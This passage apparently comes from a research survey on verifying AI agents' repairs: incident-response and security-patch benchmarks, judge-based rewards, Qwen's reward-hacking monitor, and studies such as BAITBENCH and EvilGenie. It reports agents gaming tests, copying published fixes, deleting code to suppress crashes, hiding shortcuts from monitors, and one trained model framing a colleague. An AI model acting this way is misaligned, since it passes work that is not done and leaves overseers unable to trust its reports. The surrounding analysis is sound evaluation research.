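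Tian and colleagues suggest that their metrics could serve as training rewards, since the metrics need no judge. But their scoring formula would create the same risk as other partial credit. One agent scored 25.6 almost entirely by grouping alerts and repaired nothing, so training on this score could teach an agent to write reports without attempting repairs.

Fu and colleagues test durability more directly with Incident-Arena, a benchmark of 20 outages in business applications. After the agent finishes, a program watches the system for three minutes under continuing traffic. Depending on the task, it also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, which would expose the unchanged retry settings in the hotel-booking example. The program rejects repairs that lose protected data or go outside the permitted parts of the system, so an agent cannot pass by emptying a queue or turning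 traffic away. The best agent passed 64.3% of its attempts.

Fu and colleagues list SREGym among the benchmarks that do not recheck a repair after a wait or restart, though Clark and colleagues describe a check that continues to monitor for a relapse in at least some problems. Incident-Arena does not grade the diagnosis because its designers found text-matching rules too brittle and a judge's rubric too subjective.

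### Turning a judge's scores into a reward for diagnosis

Most of this work evaluates finished agents. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*, published in March, used a judge to train one. Their system divides the work among several models: one plans the investigation, another runs read-only commands, and a third is allowed to change the system. Of these three, they trained the planner, a model with 14 billion parameters. (They also trained a separate model that rewrites the command sequences of past investigations.)

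The training data came from successful investigations, with dead ends and repeated commands removed. At each point in an investigation, the planner proposes several possible next steps, and each receives six scores from 0 to 10:

| What the score covers | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reasoning behind the next step | 0.30 |
| Choice of components to examine or change | 0.30 |
| Summary of the previous step | 0.15 |
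| Type of action (investigate, change or submit) | 0.10 |
| Valid output format | 0.10 |
| Confidence appropriate to the stage | 0.05 |

A fixed rule scores the format, and the judge scores the rest. The reward is the weighted sum of these scores, each divided by 10. Suppose a proposal earns 7 for reasoning, 9 for its choice of components, 8 for the summary, 10 for the action, 10 for the format and 6 for confidence. Its reward is 0.21 + 0.27 + 0.12 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.83. If its choice of components were wrong and scored 2 instead, the reward would be 0.62. Output that a program cannot read gets 0.09, just below the lowest possible reward for a cleanly formatted answer.

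GRPO then compares the proposals. Graded scores rarely tie, which avoids the problem of unanimous groups but makes the judge's small inconsistencies matter. If three of four proposals score 0.83 and the fourth scores 0.80 because the judge took off one point for reasoning, the fourth has an advantage of −1.73. Wu and colleagues ignore small differences between attempts for this reason, but AOI's formula does not.

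Li and colleagues kept step scores out of the reward because agents can collect them by taking extra steps. AOI avoids that problem because each reward covers one decision at a fixed point in a recorded investigation. But the reward never depends on whether the proposed step leads to the fault. A planner could learn to write reasoning that sounds good to the judge, and the reward would not correct it.

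The results suggest that training improved the planner. On 63 AIOpsLab tasks with fault types absent from training, the system's success rate rose from 33.7% to 42.9%, or about six more tasks. AIOpsLab scores these tasks without a judge, so the gain cannot come from learning what the training judge rewards. However, its repair check is weak because it accepts any repair that leaves all services running. A system using Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 41.3%, only one task fewer than the trained system.

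### Commercial incident-response models

In October 2026, Datadog, which sells monitoring software, introduced a model called Scout 1.0. Sugue (2026) reports in *Datadog launches Scout 1.0 for production issue checks* that the company started from an existing model, GLM-5.3 Flash, and trained it with reinforcement learning on simulated investigations. Datadog built the simulations from past incidents and real alert data, so it knew the cause of each one. Scout learned to gather evidence, test competing explanations and support its conclusions with data. According to Datadog, Scout matches GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on its target scenarios at between an eighth and a third of the cost.

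Cognition takes the opposite approach. Rachleff and colleagues say specialised training is one of the techniques that stop being useful as general models improve, and Devin Oncall's score on SREGym partly supports that view. Datadog's case rests largely on cost, because a cheaper model can investigate more alerts.

Sugue gives no formula for Scout's reward. With known causes, Datadog could have compared Scout's answers with labels, as Cloud-OpsBench does, or used a judge, as SREGym does. The emphasis on evidence could mean the reward also covers how Scout investigates. Scout's job is to find likely causes before an engineer steps in, so its training may not have rewarded repairs.

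## Security flaws: further automated tests in place of a judge

Incident-Arena tests some repairs by triggering the fault again, without a judge. Researchers who study security repairs take this approach further by adding automated tests, in place of a judge, until few shortcut fixes can pass. Security flaws suit this approach because an attack is often just an input that anyone can run again.

Developers find many security flaws by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of partly random inputs until one makes it crash. They usually build the program with a sanitizer, a tool that stops it at the first invalid use of memory. They can then use the crashing input to test a patch, which passes if the program builds and no longer crashes on that input. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes using such pass/fail results to improve an agent's instructions and tools. The same results could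 also be used to train a model.

### Why one crashing input is not enough

Meta illustrates the problem of fuzzing crashes with a C function that copies its input into an eight-byte buffer without checking the length. C ends each piece of text with a zero byte, so the buffer holds seven characters, and anything longer overwrites neighbouring memory. Suppose a fuzzer crashes the function with 100 letters. Four patches would stop that crash:

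| Patch | 100 letters | 20 letters | "hello" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse inputs over 50 characters | Refuses | Overflows | Prints "hello" |
| Delete the copy and the print | Prints nothing | Prints nothing | Prints nothing |
| Copy only the first seven characters | Prints seven letters | Prints seven letters | Prints "hello" |
| Refuse inputs over seven characters | Refuses | Refuses | Prints "hello" |

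Replaying the 100 letters cannot distinguish these patches. More crashing inputs would expose the 50-character limit, and ordinary inputs would expose the deletion. The last two patches both remove the flaw but treat long inputs differently.

Human developers also write patches like the 50-character limit. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. If an archive contained a file named "../escape.txt", the library would write it outside the chosen folder. In 2016 the developers made the library reject any file whose full path did not begin with the folder's path. But if the folder is called "target", the path of a neighbouring folder called "target_EVIL" begins the same way, so an attacker could still write there. The developers fixed this more than nine years later.

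### Three tests in AutoPatchBench

In April 2025 Meta published AutoPatchBench, a benchmark of 136 flaws that fuzzers had found in open-source C and C++ projects, each with the developers' own fix. It tests a patch in three stages:

- **Crash replay:** the program must build, and the original input must no longer crash it.
- **Fuzzing:** ten minutes of new inputs must not crash the patched program.
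- **Behavioural comparison:** a debugger runs the agent's version and the developers' version on the same inputs and compares their internal state.

The two versions may change different functions, so the comparison covers the arguments, return values and local variables of a function further up the call chain that leads to both changes. It runs each input three times and ignores values that vary between runs.

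Meta tried several models on 113 of the simpler flaws. Each model produced patches that passed crash replay for around 60% of the flaws, but only 5–11% of the flaws got a patch that passed all three stages. For one model, Llama 4 Maverick, security experts also reviewed every patch that had passed fuzzing:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws attempted | 113 |
| Patches that pass crash replay | 73 |
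| Patches that also pass fuzzing | 44 |
| Patches that also pass the behavioural comparison | 12 |
| Patches that the experts also accept | 5 |

The comparison rejected none of the patches that the experts accepted, but it passed seven that they rejected. One reason for such misses is that the crashing input sometimes never reached the code the developers had changed, so there was nothing to compare.

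Meta suggests using these tools to supply a training reward. If crash replay alone had set the reward, 5 of 73 rewarded patches would have been correct, assuming that the patches that failed fuzzing were wrong. With all three tests, 5 of 12 would have been correct, which is a large improvement, but more than half of the rewards would still have gone to wrong patches.

These success rates are out of date. The models are old, and Meta's simple patch generator had them assume that the cause lay in one of the functions listed in the crash report. Meta also found that models produced superficial patches more often when asked to retry within the same conversation.

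### Later results with stronger tests

In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 11 newer agents on 213 flaws. They chose flaws whose proper fix lies outside the functions in the crash report, so an agent could not find the right place by reading the report. They also moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and altered the surrounding code, because agents sometimes reproduce published fixes from memory.

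The fuzzing starts from the known crashing input and follows the same route through the program before branching off. This produced a median of 33 further crashing inputs per flaw, compared with 4 from ordinary fuzzing. A patch must stop all of these crashes, pass the project's tests, and give the same output as a reference patch on harmless inputs.

| Agent and model | Stops the original crash | Stops the related crashes too | Also keeps normal behaviour |
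|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

Crash replay also ranks agents incorrectly. GPT-5 stopped far more of the original crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks.

Codex produced 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later test. In 41 of them, it added a check near the crash, such as a length limit, but other inputs could still reach the same flaw. Another agent, Buttercup, prevented an overflow in the network tool nDPI by deleting the whole block of code that extracted details of encrypted connections.

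Comparing final output avoids a weakness in AutoPatchBench. As Shen and colleagues point out, two programs can behave identically while their internal variables differ, so AutoPatchBench, which compares those variables, may reject good patches. PatchBench also compares output only on inputs that caused no memory error before the repair. In the buffer example, it would not compare output on long inputs, so it would accept both genuine fixes. The output comparison alone rejected 18 of Codex's patches, and a manual review found that all 18 were wrong.

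When developers fix a flaw, they often add a test of how the corrected code should behave, and this test can also be used to check other patches for the flaw. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 bugs with such tests. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 90.2% of cases but passed the developers' test in only 60.7%.

One of their examples is a crash in range(), a function in the PHP language that lists the values between two endpoints. A patch can stop the crash by raising an error unless both endpoints are strings. That patch passes PHP's older tests, but it rejects a valid call that combines the number 9.9 with the string "0". The developers' new test includes that call.

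### Attacking each new patch

A fixed set of test inputs can miss a weakness that a particular patch leaves or creates. Iranmanesh and colleagues therefore use one agent to write a working attack and another to patch the program until the attack fails. The attacking agent then looks for a different way to exploit the same flaw in the patched program. Each successful attack becomes a permanent test, and the final patch must block all of them.

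Across 101 flaws in C, C++ and Java projects, the attacker found a new working attack in 41% of runs after the patch had blocked the first one. The final patches were then tested against separate attacks that neither agent had seen. Claude Code, working in a single pass, blocked 78.1% of the attacks that the official fixes block, while the two-agent method blocked 84.7%. Of the attacks that still worked against the official fixes, the single pass blocked 42.1% and the two-agent method blocked 62.5%. The additional rounds also used more computation, which may explain part of the gain.

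A language model writes these attacks, but whether an attack counts depends only on the result of running it. Ordinary tests written by a model lack this safeguard unless someone runs them on a known correct fix, and Rajan found that 61.9% of one set failed on the correct fix. The attack method also has a third result, "inconclusive", so a broken build or a timeout does not count as a blocked attack.

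Even a crash can need interpretation. For training models to reproduce known flaws, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) rejects judges because their verdicts on the same input changed from run to run. Its reward instead requires a crash of the expected type in the expected place. But fixed rules can reject valid attacks. One common rule requires an attack to cause a crash before the official fix and none after it. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) describes a valid attack on the Linux kernel that failed this rule because a related bug still crashed the fixed version. A judge that read the crash records from several versions of the kernel accepted the attack.

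### Reproducing incidents in TraceRoot

*Executable Ground Truth*, by Dhatri C and Yashwanth, applies the same idea to service outages. It describes TraceRoot, a benchmark in the programme of the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. An agent reads a system's logs and edits the faulty source file, and a program then reproduces the incident from end to end to see whether the patch works. No judge takes part, and the agent gets no credit for a convincing explanation.

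The benchmark has only five incidents. Three models with reasoning enabled solved all five, and three without it solved one each, mostly because they never finished. A model that could solve only half of such incidents would solve all five about 3% of the time. The benchmark also can't rank the three best models, since they all got perfect scores.

### Rewarding similarity when the code cannot run

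All of these tests need a program that builds and runs, which large collections of past security fixes often lack. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train on such a collection in *SeCuRepair*, an ACL paper. They reject judges as a substitute, citing a 2024 study in which leading models struggled to tell vulnerable functions from their patched versions. A judge that cannot tell them apart would reward patches almost at random.

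Newer models still do badly at this task. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) showed models the vulnerable and patched versions of a function separately. Claude Opus 4.8 classified both correctly in 17.7% of 1,000 pairs, and Grok 4.3 did so in 25.4%. Random guessing would do so in 25%. *TREAT* (2025), however, reports 90.8% for GPT-4.1 on a similar test, far above every model that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested.

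But a reward judge has an easier task if it can see what changed and compare it with a known fix. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), people compared agents' patches for 79 Linux kernel bugs with the developers' fixes, and a judge agreed with them about 90% of the time. SeCuRepair has a reference patch for every training example. Yang and colleagues could have shown these to their judge, as Li and colleagues did for failed builds, but they did not test this.

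They instead reward a patch for its similarity to the reference:

R = (S_tokens + S_syntax + S_data + S_control) / 4

Each S lies between 0 and 1. S_tokens measures shared sequences of words and symbols, and S_syntax measures shared grammatical structure. S_data compares how values pass between variables, and S_control compares the order and branching of statements. A patch that does not parse earns 0.

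The last two scores are meant to recognise a correct repair written in different words, but they work less well when the repair uses a different method. Suppose the reference patch for the eight-byte buffer copies at most "size − 1" bytes. A patch that copies "size + 1" bytes writes one byte past the end of the buffer, but it would earn nearly the full reward because it has the same data flow, the same branches and almost the same text. A patch that rejects long inputs is safe, but it adds a branch and shares less text with the reference, so it would probably earn less, and GRPO would then favour the unsafe patch.

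Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with this reward. Its CodeBLEU score on BigVul, a collection of past flaws, rose from 29.6% after supervised learning to 36.1%. CodeBLEU combines similarity of text, syntax and data flow. It overlaps heavily with the reward, so the increase does not show that the patches removed more flaws. The researchers did not run any attacks on the patched code.

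They also asked four experts to rate 309 patches from 1 to 5 for how closely their behaviour matched the reference. The experts gave 58% of the patches at least a 3, which the researchers call a workable draft, compared with 50% for GPT-4o. But a 3 can mean an incomplete fix, and only 31 of the 309 patches (10%) received a 5. This supports using the model to suggest drafts to a developer, but not relying on its patches to fix security flaws.

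### Costs, requirements and remaining gaps

Fuzzing every patch for ten minutes, as AutoPatchBench does, would take 80 minutes of machine time for each group of eight attempts in training. PatchBench reduces this by fuzzing each vulnerable program for 20 minutes in advance and replaying the stored inputs on every patch. But replaying stored inputs cannot explore new behaviour that a patch introduces, and having an agent attack each patch afresh requires further agent runs.

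Behavioural comparison also needs a correct reference. *SoK* (2025) cites a study in which about 12% of security patches were defective, with 7% not fully fixing the flaw and 5% introducing a new one. Shen and colleagues checked every reference by hand, which is hard for thousands of training tasks. A newly discovered flaw has no reference, so an agent's patch can only be compared with the vulnerable program, and a correct repair may intentionally change that program's behaviour.

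Sanitizers detect memory errors and similar faults, but they miss the archive flaw in plexus-utils because it causes no crash. To test for it, someone has to write an attack and a program that checks whether a file appeared outside the extraction folder. Flaws in access control need similar tests, written for each application's own rules.

Shen and colleagues read the Codex patches that passed all of PatchBench's tests and found that, even for memory errors, about 7% left part of the cause in place.

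## Test-based training at Qwen: judges that screen tasks and watch attempts

Companies that build training tasks automatically from public code have far too many to check by hand, which is how Shen and colleagues checked PatchBench. In June 2026 the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba published *The Verification Horizon*, which describes how the team uses judges to make test results more trustworthy. Tests still set the reward, but one judge screens the tasks before training and a monitor watches the attempts during training.

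### Screening tasks before training

The tests for each task come from a merged change to a real project, and the team keep them only if they fail on the faulty code and pass after the developers' fix. This shows that the tests respond to the fix, but not that they match the instructions the agent receives. In one task the whole instruction was "do-while loop", but the tests also required support for operators it never mentioned, so an agent that correctly added only the loop would have failed.

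The screening judge is an agent that can explore the repository, run commands and read the tests. It decides whether the instructions are clear enough to act on and whether the tests match them. A mismatch leads to false rejects when the tests are stricter than the instructions and false accepts when they are more lenient.

The team measured the judge's accuracy by comparing its decisions with human labels. The table gives the precision and recall of the judge's approvals. Each version takes a majority vote over three runs.

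| Judge | Clear instructions: precision / recall | Matching tests: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 97.3% / 92.2% | 74.0% / 78.7% |
| Qwen-Max | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
| Qwen-Max with worked examples | 100% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 78.7% |
| Qwen-Max with examples and the developers' fix | 100% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

Judging the match is harder because the judge has to understand the intended behaviour and then work out from the test code what the tests cover. In every version, more than a fifth of the tasks that the judge approved on this point had unsuitable tests.

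The percentages fit a sample with 47 well-matched tasks. If so, seeing the developers' fix helped the judge keep 41 of them instead of 37, but it also let through 13 poorly matched tasks instead of 10. The team highlight the F1 score, which rose, but precision probably matters more for a large pool of tasks, because keeping a bad task can give the wrong reward to every attempt at it, while discarding a good one loses only one task among many. A difference of three or four tasks is too small to show which version is better.

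When the team grouped tasks by how often an earlier Qwen model solved them, poor tasks were much more common among those it never solved. Without screening, a developer who keeps these tasks because they look difficult may be collecting broken ones.

The team then trained a model called Qwen-Turbo with and without the filter. Filtering improved its results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. The team published training curves but no final scores, and the curves can't show why filtering helped. The remaining tasks may have had more accurate rewards, or they may have been easier, so that more groups contained both passes and failures.

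### Monitoring how an agent passed

An agent can still earn a reward on a suitable test by finding the published fix online instead of working out a repair. To limit this, the team first removed later changes from each project's history and turned off network access for tasks that did not need it. They then reviewed Qwen-Turbo's attempts at the training tasks for remaining shortcuts.

Overall, 60.0% of attempts passed. Among the 4.3% of attempts that retrieved a ready-made solution, 72.3% passed. Attempts that interfered with the tests passed less often, at 47.3%. The team take this as a sign that their precautions had reduced the benefit of interfering.

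But these rates combine easy and hard tasks, and agents may take shortcuts mainly when a task is hard. Suppose honest attempts at a hard task pass 20% of the time, and attempts that interfere with the tests pass 47%. Interfering would look unhelpful compared with the overall 60% average, yet training on that task would reinforce it. Comparing attempts at the same task would avoid this problem.

During training, the monitor checks the full record of each attempt, including its commands, network requests and edits, against a list of suspicious patterns. If it finds a match, the training program reduces the reward for that behaviour. After each stage of training, a language-model reviewer reads a sample of recent attempts, mostly ones that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. If new shortcuts keep appearing, the team add them to the list.

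They do not give the size of the penalty, which could matter a great deal. Suppose the program subtracted 0.5 from the reward of a pass that used a shortcut, and the other seven attempts in the group failed honestly and earned 0. Under GRPO, the shortcut would still have an advantage of about +2.6, the same as without the penalty. The half rewards in CCrepairBench have the same problem. Only a penalty above 1 would put the shortcut below the honest failures. The results suggest that the actual penalty was strong enough to change the policy's behaviour.

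### Hacked and clean successes

The team call an attempt that passes the tests a hacked success if it triggers the monitor and a clean success if it doesn't. The table compares Qwen-Turbo trained with and without the monitor. The last column is the total of hacked and clean successes.

| Benchmark | Clean: without / with monitor | Hacked: without / with monitor | All passes: without / with monitor |
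|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% / 65.0% | 41.4% / 0.7% | 77.8% / 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% / 66.3% | 23.8% / 0.8% | 74.5% / 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% / 50.3% | 20.6% / 0.1% | 54.0% / 50.4% |
| Average | 40.22% / 60.53% | 28.57% / 0.56% | 68.79% / 61.09% |

The model trained without the monitor passed the tests more often on all three benchmarks, but about two-fifths of its passes were hacked. A developer who looked only at the tests would have chosen it. Its clean success rate also fell sharply late in training, so part of the 20-point difference comes from that model getting worse.

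The monitor used in training also decides which successes count as clean, so any shortcut it misses goes unpenalised and is reported as a clean success. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found with a small model that penalising what a monitor catches can teach the model to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up. Some of the fall in hacked successes from 28.57% to 0.56% could therefore come from shortcuts becoming harder to detect.

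Missed shortcuts would have to be very common to explain the whole improvement. If all of the unmonitored model's clean successes were honest, a third of the monitored model's would have to be undetected shortcuts for the two models to perform equally well. The monitor may also err in the other direction. An agent that looks up a fix can still be able to repair the bug by itself, so counting all such attempts as failures understates what the unmonitored model can do.

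The Qwen results lack a measure that does not depend on the monitor. Wong and colleagues had two such measures. They knew which of their model's answers exploited the flaw in the reward, and they tested the trained model with that flaw removed. The Qwen team could have had people inspect a sample of clean successes, or run both models again without access to the published fixes. In a separate experiment on writing whole repositories, the team did turn off network access during evaluation to prevent such shortcuts.

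An agent can pass the tests without cheating and still not fix the underlying problem. The monitor checks for illegitimate sources of information, so it isn't designed to flag a patch that the agent wrote by itself but that only suppresses the symptom. The Qwen team acknowledge this limitation and leave it to future work.

### How often agents take a planted shortcut

The Qwen-Turbo model that took shortcuts had been rewarded in training for passing tests. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) plants shortcuts in three machine-learning tasks to see whether released agents use them. In each task, an agent writes a program that makes predictions from a table of data and tries to improve its score on a public test set. The shortcut raises that score but does not work on a second, hidden test set. In one task, the public test set contains near copies of the training rows, so the program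 can copy their answers instead of learning to predict.

Two language-model judges classified 1,258 runs by seven agents. On average, they found reward hacking in 57.1% of the runs. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 20.8%. Kimi's rate was low partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among its runs that did record experiments, the rate was 46.8%.

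The label may not fit some of these runs, because in half of them the agent was told only to improve the score, and using every regularity in the data is a reasonable way to do that. The other half give stronger evidence because their instructions explicitly ruled out gains from duplicated or overlapping data. The rate in these runs was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% in the others. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the difference, as its rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%.

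In 59% of the runs that both judges classified as reward hacking, the agent had identified the shortcut or questioned its validity in its notes. A monitor that reads those notes could find this evidence, which a test of the finished program would miss.

Prasad and colleagues also have outside evidence of a kind the Qwen results lack. On the two tasks that involve predicting a number, the typical error rose by about 1.0 on the hidden data in runs classified as reward hacking, and by about 0.01 in the others. This gap shows that the planted shortcuts failed on new data, but it does not independently confirm the judges' verdicts, because the judges saw these scores. The rates may not carry over to code repair, and newer models have since replaced the early-2026 agents.

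Learning to exploit rewards might also affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned reward hacking on coding tasks later misbehaved in unrelated evaluations. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with open models and got inconsistent results. One of their worst models, which they had first trained on documents describing the hacks, framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one test but misbehaved in less than 6% of trials on three others. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, left out such documents and used more varied tasks. Their models also hacked rewards on some new tasks but showed essentially no broader misbehaviour.

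### Judges that operate a web page

Tests are less useful when an agent builds a web page, because they cannot show whether the page looks good or its animations run smoothly. For these tasks, the Qwen team let a judge set the reward. The first version, a static judge, reads the source code and screenshots and scores the page against a checklist that averages about 26 items.

The static judge ranked eight models in much the same order as people did, with a rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.91. But it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons between two models' pages, though frequent ties could explain some of the disagreement. Because training depends on comparisons within a task, a judge that ranks models well over 671 tasks may still give poor rewards.

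The second version, an interactive judge, operates the page in three steps:

1. A model reads information about the page and the checklist, then writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form.
2. A program carries out these actions in a browser and records what happens.
3. A judge scores frames from the recording, together with the source code, against the checklist.

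Writing the whole list of actions at once takes less compute than choosing each action after seeing the result of the last one, but the model cannot adapt if the page behaves unexpectedly.

Models trained with static judges learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores without a matching improvement in the pages. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher. The team say this is because the reward comes from how the page behaves instead of from its source code. That can be only part of the explanation, since the interactive judge reads the source code too.

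They also used the interactive judge to pick the best page from each set of four, then trained another model on the chosen pages. That model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. This is better evidence than the training curves because the human evaluation did not depend on the judge.

In a cleaner comparison, *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trained one scoring model on code alone and another on recordings of an agent using the finished application, with no code. When the reward came from the recordings, the policy wrote 35.7% less code and build failures fell by 7.2 percentage points, with pages of similar quality. Padding the code can't directly raise a score that is based only on recordings.

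Judges that operate the page also have weaknesses. In *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model mainly on browser games, with a judge that scored each game after an agent had played it. As training went on, the games worked better but looked worse. The model had learned to simplify the graphics and leave out features while keeping a few interactions that were easy to verify.

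To prevent this, the researchers had a capable model make a reference version of each game before training. A second judge compares screenshots of the two versions and deducts points if the policy's version clearly looks worse:

R = (interaction score − visual deduction) / 100

For example, if simpler graphics raise a game's interaction score from 75 to 80 but lead to a deduction of 20, the game's reward falls from 0.75 to 0.60 instead of rising to 0.80. With this correction and a method for crediting the code behind successful actions, the model's score on a separate games benchmark rose from 68.8 to 75.3, and its accuracy on ordinary web pages rose from 48.8% to 56.9%.

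In *WebCoder* (2026), the judge also builds, runs and inspects the application, but it ignores the agent's own account of its work, so the agent cannot raise its score with a persuasive description.

### Whether every fixed reward eventually fails

The Qwen team conclude that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, so developers have to keep improving their checks and judges along with the model. They argue that people never fully specify what they want, so every check or judge measures only an approximation of it. Training then reinforces any behaviour that satisfies the approximation, including behaviour nobody wants, and a more capable model can find more of this unwanted behaviour.

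They also cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide correctly for every possible program whether the program behaves in a given way. But training only requires a procedure that is accurate enough on the repairs a particular model produces, and the theorem does not rule that out.

Two of the team's experiments fit their claim. Without the monitor, Qwen-Turbo kept passing many tests while its clean success rate fell, and the static web-page judges rewarded increasingly long code. In both cases, a fixed reward became less reliable as training continued. Greater ability may not have caused this, because a model can also discover a shortcut by making more attempts. Training models of different strengths on the same reward would help separate the two explanations.

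The monitoring experiment doesn't test whether updates are necessary either, because the team compared a continually updated monitor only with having no monitor. A third run that kept the original list of patterns unchanged would show how much the updates added. If an independent measure showed that this run also kept hacked successes near zero, the case for constant updating would be much weaker.

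Some of the web-page results count against the claim, at least over the length of these training runs. Training with the interactive judge avoided the growth in code length seen with the static judges. Wang and colleagues' original reward failed, but they fixed the problem with reference pages prepared before training. A stronger model, or one trained for longer, might still learn to exploit either reward.

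Updating a judge can also make it worse. When the Qwen team gave a judge of whole repositories a longer and more detailed set of rules, it picked the best candidate on 59.6% of tasks, down from 67.4%. Developers therefore need to test each new version before training with it. They can avoid some updates by removing opportunities for shortcuts. For example, even a more capable agent cannot copy a published fix it cannot access, although it may find another shortcut the developers did not foresee.

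## How often judges are right when their verdicts are checked

Developers test a judge on attempts whose correct verdict they already know. They can establish that verdict by asking people, running the code, or planting a fault in correct work. CCrepairBench and SREGym both used experts. The CCrepairBench judge scored 0.602 in macro F1, and the SREGym judge agreed with its expert on 95 of 100 diagnoses. Other studies have found judges that make almost no mistakes and judges whose approvals are wrong half the time. Much of a judge's accuracy depends on what it has to decide and what it can read.

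### Recognising cheating in contest solutions

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026; first published November 2025) is a benchmark that gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems and several ways to cheat. Agents could read or edit the file of test cases, or edit the script that runs the tests. The researchers also held back up to ten tests per problem to see whether these would expose programs written only for the visible tests.

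The judge read the problem statement and the agent's final program, then classified the program as reward hacking, a legitimate attempt, or a heuristic solution. A heuristic solution works on many test cases without solving the problem in general (for example, by always returning 0 for large inputs). People then reviewed the submissions that a judge or another detection method had flagged as possible reward hacking.

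GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes when judging 290 submissions from Codex and Claude Code on the 145 problems with clear instructions and valid tests. GPT-5 made one, flagging a legitimate program because it contained an adjustable parameter. This is good evidence that such judges rarely flag legitimate programs. The evidence that they rarely miss hacks is much weaker, because only four of the 290 submissions were hacks. A judge that misses a third of hacks would still catch all four about 20% of the time. People also read only some of the submissions that no method had flagged, so they could have missed other hacks.

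The held-out tests added little. They falsely flagged honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every held-out test, though no hard-coded solution to a clear problem did. The researchers drew the held-out tests at random from the same set as the visible ones, so both had the same gaps. Tests written to cover those gaps might have done better.

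### Predicting what a new test will catch

In an audit of code-training environments first published in June 2026, Rajan tested a judge on 11 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For these tasks, a model wrote new tests meant to reject patches that had wrongly passed the original tests. The judge then decided whether each new test would block the patch it was aimed at. Rajan checked the judge's answers by running each test on that patch and on the developers' fix. A useful test fails on the wrong patch and passes on the fix.

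The judge claimed 92 times that a test would block its target. For 31 of these claims, execution could not settle the matter, for example because the patch no longer applied to the code. The other 61 turned out as follows:

| Result of running the test | Claims |
|---|---|
| It passes on the fix and fails on the wrong patch, so the judge was right. | 31 |
| It fails on the developers' fix, so it would reject correct work. | 14 |
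| It passes on both, so it blocks nothing. | 16 |

Many of the tests that failed on the fix had simple bugs, such as a wrong import path. Rajan could remove such tests by running each one on the fix before asking the judge. In the three runs with this filter, 26 of 42 claims were right. In the run without it, the judge's verdicts implied that the new tests had repaired seven of the eight tasks that actually accepted wrong patches, but execution confirmed only one of these repairs.

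The 31 out of 61 figure covers only the judge's approvals. When refusals are also counted, the judge's verdicts agreed moderately with the execution results (kappa = 0.41) among tests that passed on the developers' fix. Many of the tests were also bad, and the more bad tests a judge assesses, the more of its approvals will be wrong.

### Why the two results differ

In EvilGenie, the evidence of cheating is usually in the program itself, such as code that opens the test file or a list of expected answers, so the judge only has to recognise it. Rajan's judge had to predict how a test would run against two versions of a large project such as Django, where a single wrong import changes the result. Running the test gives the result directly, so there is little reason to ask a judge.

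The size of the code affects how accurate judges are, even when the question stays the same. Gabor and colleagues cite ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests an agent can pass only by cheating. Judges detected cheating much less reliably in its SWE-bench repositories than in its contest problems.

Judges can also assess correctness well when programs are short. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag had six models review short Python and Java programs in November 2026. When the models gave only a verdict, they accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. They rejected 5.9% of the correct programs when they also had to explain the verdict and propose a fix, so these extra tasks can make a judge stricter.

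Under the benchmarks' original labels and scoring, the false-reject rate was 20.3%. In many of these apparent false rejects, the judge was right and the label was wrong. One benchmark's test code defined its checks but never ran them, and Farrag later found defects in 79 programs that had passed a first audit. But Farrag looked for such defects only in programs that a model had rejected. A defective program that every model accepted would still count as correct, so the 1.0% false-accept rate may be too low.

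A judge's accuracy can depend as much on the choice of model as on the task. Farrag cites RTLReview-Bench, in which 12 models reviewed hardware designs that simulation had shown to be correct or buggy. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but the share of correct designs they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%.

### Judging what an agent did on a phone

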